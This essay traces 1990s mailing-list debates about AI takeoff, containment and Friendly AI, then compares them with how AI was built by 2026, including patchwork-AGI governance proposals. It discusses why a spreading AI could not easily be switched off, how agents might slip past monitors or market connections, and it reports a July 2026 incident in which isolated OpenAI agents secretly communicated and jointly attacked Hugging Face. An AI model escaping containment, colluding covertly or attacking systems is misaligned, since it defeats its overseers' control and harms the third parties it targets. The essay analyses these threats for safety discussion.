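- Researchers would keep AI experiments that used evolution on machines with no network connection, and wipe the machines before using them for anything else.
- Programmers would give the internet provably secure protocols, pay hackers to break them, and release a worm of their own to find the remaining holes.
- Operators would monitor traffic worldwide, and have a way to shut down parts of the network in hardware that no program could override.
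- Nobody would make an AI smarter than a chimpanzee or a dog until people were ready.
- Somebody would keep track of AI researchers, sales of computer clusters and what the buyers did with them.
- Scientists would speed up research on uploading and space settlement. A small group of uploads would act as regulators until as many people as possible were safe, and then lift the restrictions.

Leitl wrote that he didn't like half of what he had proposed. Clemmensen replied within hours that the most important fixes would come too late. Millions of connected computers ran vulnerable operating systems, and Microsoft would change its practices only if forced, which would take years. Some of the defences were themselves dangerous. Anyone who corrupted a friendly worm would have a hostile one that the system trusted, and a program clever enough to recognise an AI in network traffic would already be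 nearly intelligent. Watching people wouldn't work either, because any office building or computer shop could become a cluster, there were far too many computer scientists, and a bureaucracy large enough to watch them all would be corruptible.

Clemmensen's objections are good, but they show only that the defences would be imperfect. Leitl told another critic that he wasn't offering absolute security and wanted to reduce the number of "potential nuclei" for a limited time. This fits Clemmensen's own comparison to supercooled water, which tends to stay liquid longer if it contains fewer specks for ice to form on. In June Leitl suggested making software companies legally liable for insecure systems. Rafal Smigrodzki agreed that networks needed better defences but pointed out that most AI researchers said they wanted to develop their AIs locally. Network security would not constrain such an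 AI until it tried to leave the laboratory.

| Measure | Who could act, and when | Designed system | Programmer joining existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals | The design team, before the first run | Possible, but easy to get wrong | He doesn't know that he needs to |
| Testing before release | The design team, while the AI is weaker than its testers | Useful until the AI can fake the results | The first trial run starts the process |
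| Agreement among builders | Research groups and governments, years ahead | Possible if there are few groups | Hopeless, with so many potential builders |
| Guarding networks | Software companies and network operators, over several years | Makes escape slower | Takes away most of the computers he needs |
| Watching ordinary tools | Software companies and governments, at any time | Little help, except for tracking large computers | Very hard, since the same tools have innocent uses |
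| Influencing unknown programmers | Anyone who writes in public, at any time | May reach future members of the team | One of the few ways to reach him at all |

Guarding networks helps in both scenarios, and it was worth doing anyway because ordinary viruses and thieves use the same security holes. Public argument about values also helps in both. Clemmensen's student may well read the Extropians list, and he might pause before his first trial run if he had read More's advice. This is a weak measure, since one careless reader would be enough to defeat it, but it takes almost no effort.

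The safety measures people favoured also depended on how quickly they thought an AI would improve. In May 2003 Goertzel told people arguing about safe AI that their most important division was between those who thought a hard takeoff (very rapid improvement) reasonably likely and those who expected gradual progress. Police, courts and programmers can correct mistakes as they find them if progress is gradual, but in a hard takeoff they have to rely on work they did beforehand.

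### Why not just switch it off?

Clemmensen advised people not to worry that S would end all human life, because S would do so only after due consideration. He was more concerned about the first few weeks, when people who felt threatened by >Web might try to stop it. The least disruptive way would be to shut down every computer, or at least every network. But by then nearly all economic activity would depend on the network, so a shutdown would cause havoc and probably civil unrest or war. He also thought a shutdown was unlikely to work if >Web already controlled more than a few computers.

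He was probably right. A copy on a single disk could start again when the network came back, so people would have to keep everything off until they had checked every machine. In his story about the student, pulling one plug at 2 a.m. would have stopped the program, but nobody had any reason to, and by 6 a.m. it was everywhere. Leitl's hardware controls were meant to make a shutdown less ruinous by letting operators cut off part of the network and return its machines to a safe state. A designed AI that its builders keep off the network is much easier to stop, as long as they notice something wrong.

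Clemmensen also saw an early danger that people would discover that human work had become pointless and stay at home. That could be disastrous if it happened before >Web could generate power and deliver food. The danger would arise only if >Web didn't remain covert. Secrecy would therefore avert it, but would also prevent anyone from objecting.

### Yudkowsky's turn to Friendly AI

In 1998 Yudkowsky was in as much of a hurry as Clemmensen. He told Brown that he wanted to build a seed AI primarily to beat the nanotechnologists. If they got there first, he expected "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything, within a few years. He thought that slowing nanotechnology down would only hand it to Saddam Hussein. He also thought someone would eventually build a seed AI, so he saw safety as a question of when it would be built and by whom.

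He still relied on moral convergence, so he also told Bostrom that it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard early, before it picked up speed, and get into the driver's seat. Bostrom thought they should favour human survival even if doing so was slightly immoral, because they wanted to survive and the universe had room for a few inefficient humans.

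By April 2001 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about kindness but still opposed slowing down. Leitl asked him to "just hold the horses until we're ready", and praised Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had called on people to give up certain dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that some risk was unavoidable, and that people who couldn't tolerate any would choose badly. They would turn down a 20 per cent risk for a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of complete safety and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk, even though the gamble's total risk is 59.4 per cent. Yudkowsky had invented these numbers, and Leitl had asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. Yudkowsky also feared that rogue factions would continue in secret, and he wanted Leitl to explain in equal detail why going slower would reduce the danger.

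*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published that June by the non-profit Singularity Institute, was a nearly book-length answer to the question Clemmensen had asked five years earlier. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world and however far it advances after that. He ruled out methods that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, since these would eventually fail. He also assumed that nobody could constrain an AI by force, so his approach did not rely on the police.

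Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's example in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, turns the solar system into computers to do so. Everyone who hears the story knows this is unfriendly. He argued that if an AI fully understood how people make that judgement, designers might not have to compromise between usefulness and safety. An AI could still understand the judgement and ignore it, so much of the book is about how to design its goals. He wanted it to respond to what its programmers intended, even when they expressed it badly. Ideally, it would do the friendly thing even if all the programmers were wrong about what that was.

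The book also answers Hanson's idea of rival AIs. Suppose that every new seed AI founds its own community and most are good. If people keep building them, one will eventually be an aggressor and overrun everyone without impregnable defences. Clemmensen reasoned the same way about the one researcher who chooses the wrong goal. Yudkowsky concluded that the first Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that prevented anyone from coercing anyone else, though he left the decision to the AI. A Sysop would remove the danger of a hostile AI built later, but it would expose everyone to any mistake in the first AI. Leitl thought an AI couldn't be both docile and powerful, so any powerful AI, including the first, would be dangerous.

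*Creating Friendly AI* still rated regulation and relinquishment as bad policies, and said there was no good reason for a Friendly AI not to race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky stopped favouring speed only in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. Until then he had acknowledged the risk without feeling that it could really happen. He decided that he wasn't ready to write code and should not proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

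He also rejected the claim, which he had once made himself, that careful builders would lose to careless ones. He suspected that researchers who said this could vividly imagine a rival beating them but not their own project killing six billion people. In the comments below the essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who solved it before building was unlikely to win. Another reader replied that there was no point in getting there faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. Clemmensen had described the same dilemma twelve years earlier, and neither commenter had a way to make careless builders wait.

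### The reunion debate

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, another prominent subscriber, debated AI again online. Later that month, Mindplex published an account by a writer who describes himself as "unapologetically in the hardline pro-AI camp". He attributes several arguments only to "other participants", so it isn't always clear who made them.

Max More emphasised the danger of not using advanced AI, arguing that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help. Clemmensen had made the same argument about people who die during a delay. In 1996 More had been the one asking researchers to attend to a superintelligence's values, which is compatible with his later view.

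Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He said nobody can inspect how today's language models work or know why they act as they do, which he thinks makes it nearly impossible to give them the right goals. Other participants replied that these models may only be tools for building a different system that could be transparent and reason like a scientist. Yudkowsky had hoped for something similar from his seed AI.

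In 2026 he proposed a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if the bombing started a conventional war. In 2001 he had argued that restrictions would drive the work into secrecy. The treaty can succeed only if building a superintelligence takes a data centre that somebody can find, so it would be useless against Clemmensen's student, who started in a dormitory.

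The others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, which they called the "Swiss cheese" model. They hoped for a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against AI risks. This is closer to what Hanson and Leitl had wanted, and it has the same weakness if one AI gets far ahead. The approach also works only if the layers fail in different places, and an AI that looks for holes may find a way through all of them. Some participants thought people might be safer if they enhanced their own brains or merged with AI, but Yudkowsky was sceptical.

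Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he himself might have invented the paper-clip maximiser, the later version of Bostrom's bench machine. Vita-More said that the four of them were "not aligned," even though they were good people who had known each other for decades.

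## How AI was in fact built, compared with both scenarios

Clemmensen's ten-year deadline for the singularity passed on 31 August 2006, and the singularity had not happened. He was still defending the date in July 2001, about halfway through, when he told the list that he was working for a company whose new internet router could be expanded to carry more than a petabit (a million billion bits) per second. He joked that the singularity could be delayed only by the inertia of the cable and telephone companies, one of which had taken four years to reach his street.

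That October Clemmensen still thought the world was "on track for 2006". He put Yudkowsky's date at 2008 and most others between 2020 and 2050. Steve Nichols, a subscriber, compared the singularity to the predictions of millennial sects, except that it was "more of a moveable feast", which let believers make excuses when it failed to arrive. Clemmensen answered that forecasts of the singularity followed trend lines, while the sects relied on faith. Nichols's complaint doesn't fit Clemmensen very well, because Clemmensen kept to a date that could turn out wrong. In January 2002 he admitted that the date was arbitrary, but said it was "not completely ridiculous" and that everyone else who had revised a forecast seemed to have moved it closer to his.

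In October 1997 Yudkowsky wrote that he and Clemmensen both believed the singularity could come at any time, though he explained that he meant potential more than probability. By 2002 he knew of nobody but Clemmensen who predicted it for 2006. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk given less than six months after Clemmensen's deadline, Vinge (2007) still found it plausible that people would create or become creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual dimension "in the fairly near future", but he asked his audience to consider the alternative. Vinge's own predicted range, 2005 to 2030, has a few years left.

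The failure counts against Clemmensen's reasoning as well as his date. He thought the breakthrough needed would get smaller as computing capacity grew. At the rate he cited, a doubling every eighteen months, computers would become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years, and many more programmers were online by the end of that period. If a modest program for joining existing tools had been the only thing missing, it should have become easier to find every year. AI advanced after 2006 mainly because researchers trained large neural networks on examples, a route Clemmensen had mentioned as possible but had not recommended.

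### Trained systems

The best-known AI systems of 2026 are built around large language models, neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a passage of text. Backpropagation then changes the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text and computer code, most of it from the internet. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next stage. The company trains the model on examples of good answers, has people compare the model's answers, and then trains it to produce the kind they prefer.

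Clemmensen was right that the internet would supply most of the material. A neural network could learn to program from code such as Linux, which volunteers had written for other purposes. But Clemmensen had expected a programmer to connect working programs, whereas a model in training uses them only as examples.

He was wrong about the computers. The processors in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so companies put them close together in costly data centres instead of borrowing idle workstations. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* lists chip production, the electricity grid and connection bandwidth among the things that could still hold AI back, and nobody can seize those overnight.

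Bostrom came closest to predicting how AI was built among the people who wanted to design a system. He had expected a network with a fairly simple initial architecture to acquire most of its organisation by learning. But he imagined it learning from cameras, microphones and the adults around it, whereas companies made substantial progress with text alone. Yudkowsky had planned a special module for perceiving code, but language models learned to program without one.

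| | Existing-resources scenario | Engineered scenario | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Programs and data already on the internet | Mostly code written for the purpose | Mostly text and code from the internet |
| Builder | One programmer | A research team | Large companies |
| Computers | Any that the programmer can reach | A supercomputer, or many machines working together | Data centres built for the work |
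| Source of general ability | The human partner | The design, or learning rules that people chose | Training |
| What the builders understand | The tools, but not the human mind | The design, at least at first | The training method, and only part of the result |
| Who sets the goals | The human partner | The designers | The company in training, then the user |

The result is hard to understand because training doesn't give each number or artificial neuron a job that a person could name. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers can now separate some of these concepts with a method called a sparse autoencoder, and can trace a few of the mechanisms inside a model. However, Tomašev and colleagues note that nobody has settled how faithfully such explanations describe the model, or how well the methods will work at scale. Developers therefore still have to test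 what a model does. The model didn't come together by chance, since developers planned its training in detail, but they didn't design the mind that training produced.

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to read its own source code and improve it. The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds the model's numbers, and the model's abilities are in those numbers. So a model can be excellent at programming and still have little insight into itself. It helps improve AI much as a human engineer does, by writing code and running experiments used to train the next model.

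Training also provides a step missing from Clemmensen's story, the one from faster programs to more intelligent ones. If a company makes its training code faster, it can train a model more for the same money, which usually makes the model more capable. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the figures depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that they don't measure the speed-up of real training.

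### People and programs writing software together

Clemmensen expected the partnership between people and computers to start with software, where it is now routine. Programmers type a request in ordinary language and read the response, rather than using the joystick he envisioned.

According to Anthropic, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the lines of code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People may have written much less than a fifth, because the company's method misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that other programs generated.

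The company also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A fifth of that is 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so unless engineers were typing more than before, programs must have written a good part of that fifth too. These figures don't measure how much more useful work the engineers did, since a person can add a thousand lines without improving anything.

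In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate it. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, thought an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

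Trained models now do much of the pattern recognition that Clemmensen left to the human. Anthropic's staff still choose the goals, and the company thinks its models are much weaker at this. It tested them on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Various models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, chose between the model's proposal and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent in April 2026.

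Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher chose badly, so the comparison was unfair to the researchers. On 127 other moments where the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Together, the two results suggest that the models can offer a useful second opinion but can't yet replace the person who decides where the research should go.

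Another experiment gave Claude more freedom. A group of agents (programs that let a model use tools and work through a task step by step) studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

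Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it, so human review has become the slow part, which fits Sandberg's argument about bottlenecks. Clemmensen had expected people to decide quickly once the computer displayed a problem properly, but an engineer has to understand a few hundred lines of code before deciding whether to accept them. Anthropic has given some of the reviewing to Claude as well. When the company reran past changes through its automated reviewer, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

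In September 2026 Anthropic published a new measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.

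On this scale, most of Anthropic's research is a human-computer collaboration of roughly the kind Clemmensen wanted, but it takes place inside a large company. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Outsiders use the tools too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 4.5 per cent of all public changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. So far this looks more like Clemmensen's swell than his spike, since many people have received the improvements within months of the inventors.

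All of these figures come from a company describing its own product. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observed that the public's information about automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. METR's October assessment is better evidence because it drew on internal data. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's.

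### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

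The student in Clemmensen's scenario broke into other people's computers on purpose. OpenAI built its agents deliberately but did not sanction what they did, so deliberate design did not give the builders the control that people on the list had hoped for. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside a test environment. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test would score them, so the incident was not a runaway of the sort Clemmensen described.

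### General ability from many limited systems

The idea that a general intelligence might come from connecting narrower programs persisted after Clemmensen's forecast failed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) describes how its writer once dismissed AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks" but changed their mind because of cognitive science, which showed that the separate mechanisms of a brain can look just as unintelligent close up. The essay suggests that broad AI might therefore come from a lot of narrow AI, if people combined the parts in the right way. It expects this to happen gradually across society.

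Eric Drexler, whose work on molecular machines the Extropians had recommended to newcomers, developed a version of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). According to Tomašev and colleagues, he argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. A service might translate a document or design a circuit and then stop. It needs no goal beyond its task, but people could combine enough services to do almost any intellectual work.

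Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do. This is a lower standard than superintelligence, but they think their argument applies to both. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent.

They illustrate the mechanism with a financial report. One agent receives the request and divides it into tasks. It assigns a second agent to search for market news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth to write and run code that finds the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone. With enough kinds of specialist and a good way of finding the right one, the group might be able to handle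 nearly any task.

Agents need shared standards before they can do this across companies. Two already exist, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. These standards resemble the links that Clemmensen's student had to write himself.

The reason to expect a network is mostly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough, which creates a market for specialists. Like Forste's Hayek argument, this one relies on dispersed knowledge, but here the AIs could do most of the trading with one another.

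How quickly the network grows depends on how hard it is to put agents to work. Electricity and computers took years to raise productivity because firms first had to reorganise, and the same may happen with agents. But if common standards make this much easier, adoption could outpace the safety measures.

The hypothesis resembles Clemmensen's in two ways. First, Tomašev and colleagues allow that the change could be sudden if somebody introduces a much better orchestrator, the program that divides up tasks and assigns each part to an agent. The orchestrator would then be the seed, and the existing agents the supercooled liquid. Second, they consider a network with no orchestrator, whose agents find each other and buy the skills they lack.

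Secondly, the network may include people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this arguably makes the idea trivial, since a collective with human help might easily reach AGI or superintelligence. But they still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents choose the objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work. In >Web, by contrast, the human set the goals and the machine did the narrow jobs.

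The older question of design versus emergence has survived too. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on markets for agents, classifies these markets by whether people create them intentionally and by how easily transactions cross their boundaries. The paper treats an unplanned market with nothing separating it from the human economy as the default, in which case agents are taking part in that economy.

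### What the patchwork hypothesis asks of safety work

Most AI safety methods apply to a single model being trained by one company, which can test it, correct it and delay its release. If general ability belongs to a network, there may be no single developer who could do this, and the ability may emerge without anyone noticing. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the gap between checking each agent and being sure about the system they form. In the financial example, every agent could pass its own safety test and the group could still do something no test had covered.

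Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- The first layer is the design of the market. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment with guarded connections to the outside. Each would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and might have to deposit money that it would lose for malicious behaviour. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose too fast.
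- The second covers individual agents, which would have to meet minimum standards before entering the market. Authorised people would need a reliable way to stop an agent along with any work it had passed to others.
- Monitoring is the third. Overseers would look for sudden improvements in what groups could do, and for clusters of agents that kept working closely together and might be turning into an "intelligence core".
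- The fourth consists of laws, insurance and international agreements, including limits on how much computing power one group could accumulate.

They also suggest charging agents for the harm they do to others. If one agent fills a shared database with near copies of existing entries, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. With a fee that rises with the amount of repetition, adding an entry that was 95 per cent redundant would cost far more than adding a new fact.

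Much of this develops Hanson's view that institutions can restrain agents whose values differ. It has an advantage over his original version because a market's designers can set the rules before the agents enter. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers could watch the transactions instead of trying to interpret one opaque mind.

That holds only while the agents use the channels that people are watching. The OpenAI agents in July were not supposed to have any channel. Market designers also have to open some connections to the outside world, because a market that can't affect it has little economic value, and each connection is a possible way out for the agents.

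Human approval of important actions is another safeguard, but agents could produce more requests than people can examine. At Anthropic alone, according to Mint, one monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person.

Tomašev and colleagues admit two other weaknesses. Safety checks cost money and take time, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers will pay more for a safety certificate. Someone also has to run the registry, the monitors and the circuit breakers, and if a powerful company or the patchwork itself took control of them, it could use them as weapons. Clemmensen had made a similar objection to Leitl's friendly worm.

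### Arguments against the patchwork

Part of the case for a patchwork is already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person about twelve hours, and Mythos Preview tasks that take at least sixteen. Models still fail at things people find easy, but if one model can write the whole financial report, the network of specialists saves money without adding any general ability.

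Passing work between agents also creates opportunities for error. If a task needs ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. A network can include agents that check the results, but it then needs a way to determine which checkers are reliable. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use mathematical arguments to show how systems of specialists can learn more efficiently than one large model, but they also have to explain why current multi-agent systems are unstable.

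A harder problem arises when a task belongs to no specialist, as Goertzel said of narrow modules in 2001. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) answers that human expertise is also brittle and confined to particular fields, so an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules would deserve to count as general intelligence. This may be right about what "general intelligence" should cover, but it doesn't explain how the archipelago would deal with the first case of a new disease, for which it has no module. Somebody, or some fairly general model, has to recognise that the case is new.

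*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) supports the network scenario. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not better individual brains, so the next one will probably be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people. But it also argues that reasoning models have learned to have something like a debate within a single train of thought. If so, one model can provide some of the benefits of a group, which weakens the case for expecting separate agents.

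A group's success also does not prove that the group has a new ability. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for a statistical test that separates information several agents hold in common from information that exists only in their combined behaviour, which the paper calls synergy. The researcher Riedl applied this test to groups of AI agents under three conditions. Agents with no special instructions showed strong synergy but hardly coordinated. When he gave them different personas, they took on stable, distinct roles. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their actions complemented one another in pursuing the goal. Performance improved only when the agents were both different and coordinated.

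The experiment supports the claim that a group of agents can have properties its members lack. But it counts against the idea that connecting agents is enough, because the useful kind of group behaviour appeared after a person changed the instructions.

Hanson's doubts about easy improvements bear on the sudden version, in which a better orchestrator turns an ordinary network into an AGI. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with another, and that getting many details right mattered more. The Transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, is at least one large exception since he left the field. Anthropic counts it among the few real breakthroughs in AI's recent history, though it adds that such ideas arrive years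 apart. Even the Transformer needed years of larger and larger training runs before it could do what models do now, whereas a new orchestrator could use already trained agents immediately.

People may design the network deliberately. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses collectives of agents that are each already generally intelligent, and allows that companies might organise them deliberately or that markets might produce them. *Holos* (2026), a system for very large numbers of agents on the web, is a deliberate attempt to produce collective intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues worry less about projects of this kind, because their developers can include safeguards from the start. Nobody can do that if thousands of firms each connect a few agents to save money and only the network as a whole has general ability.
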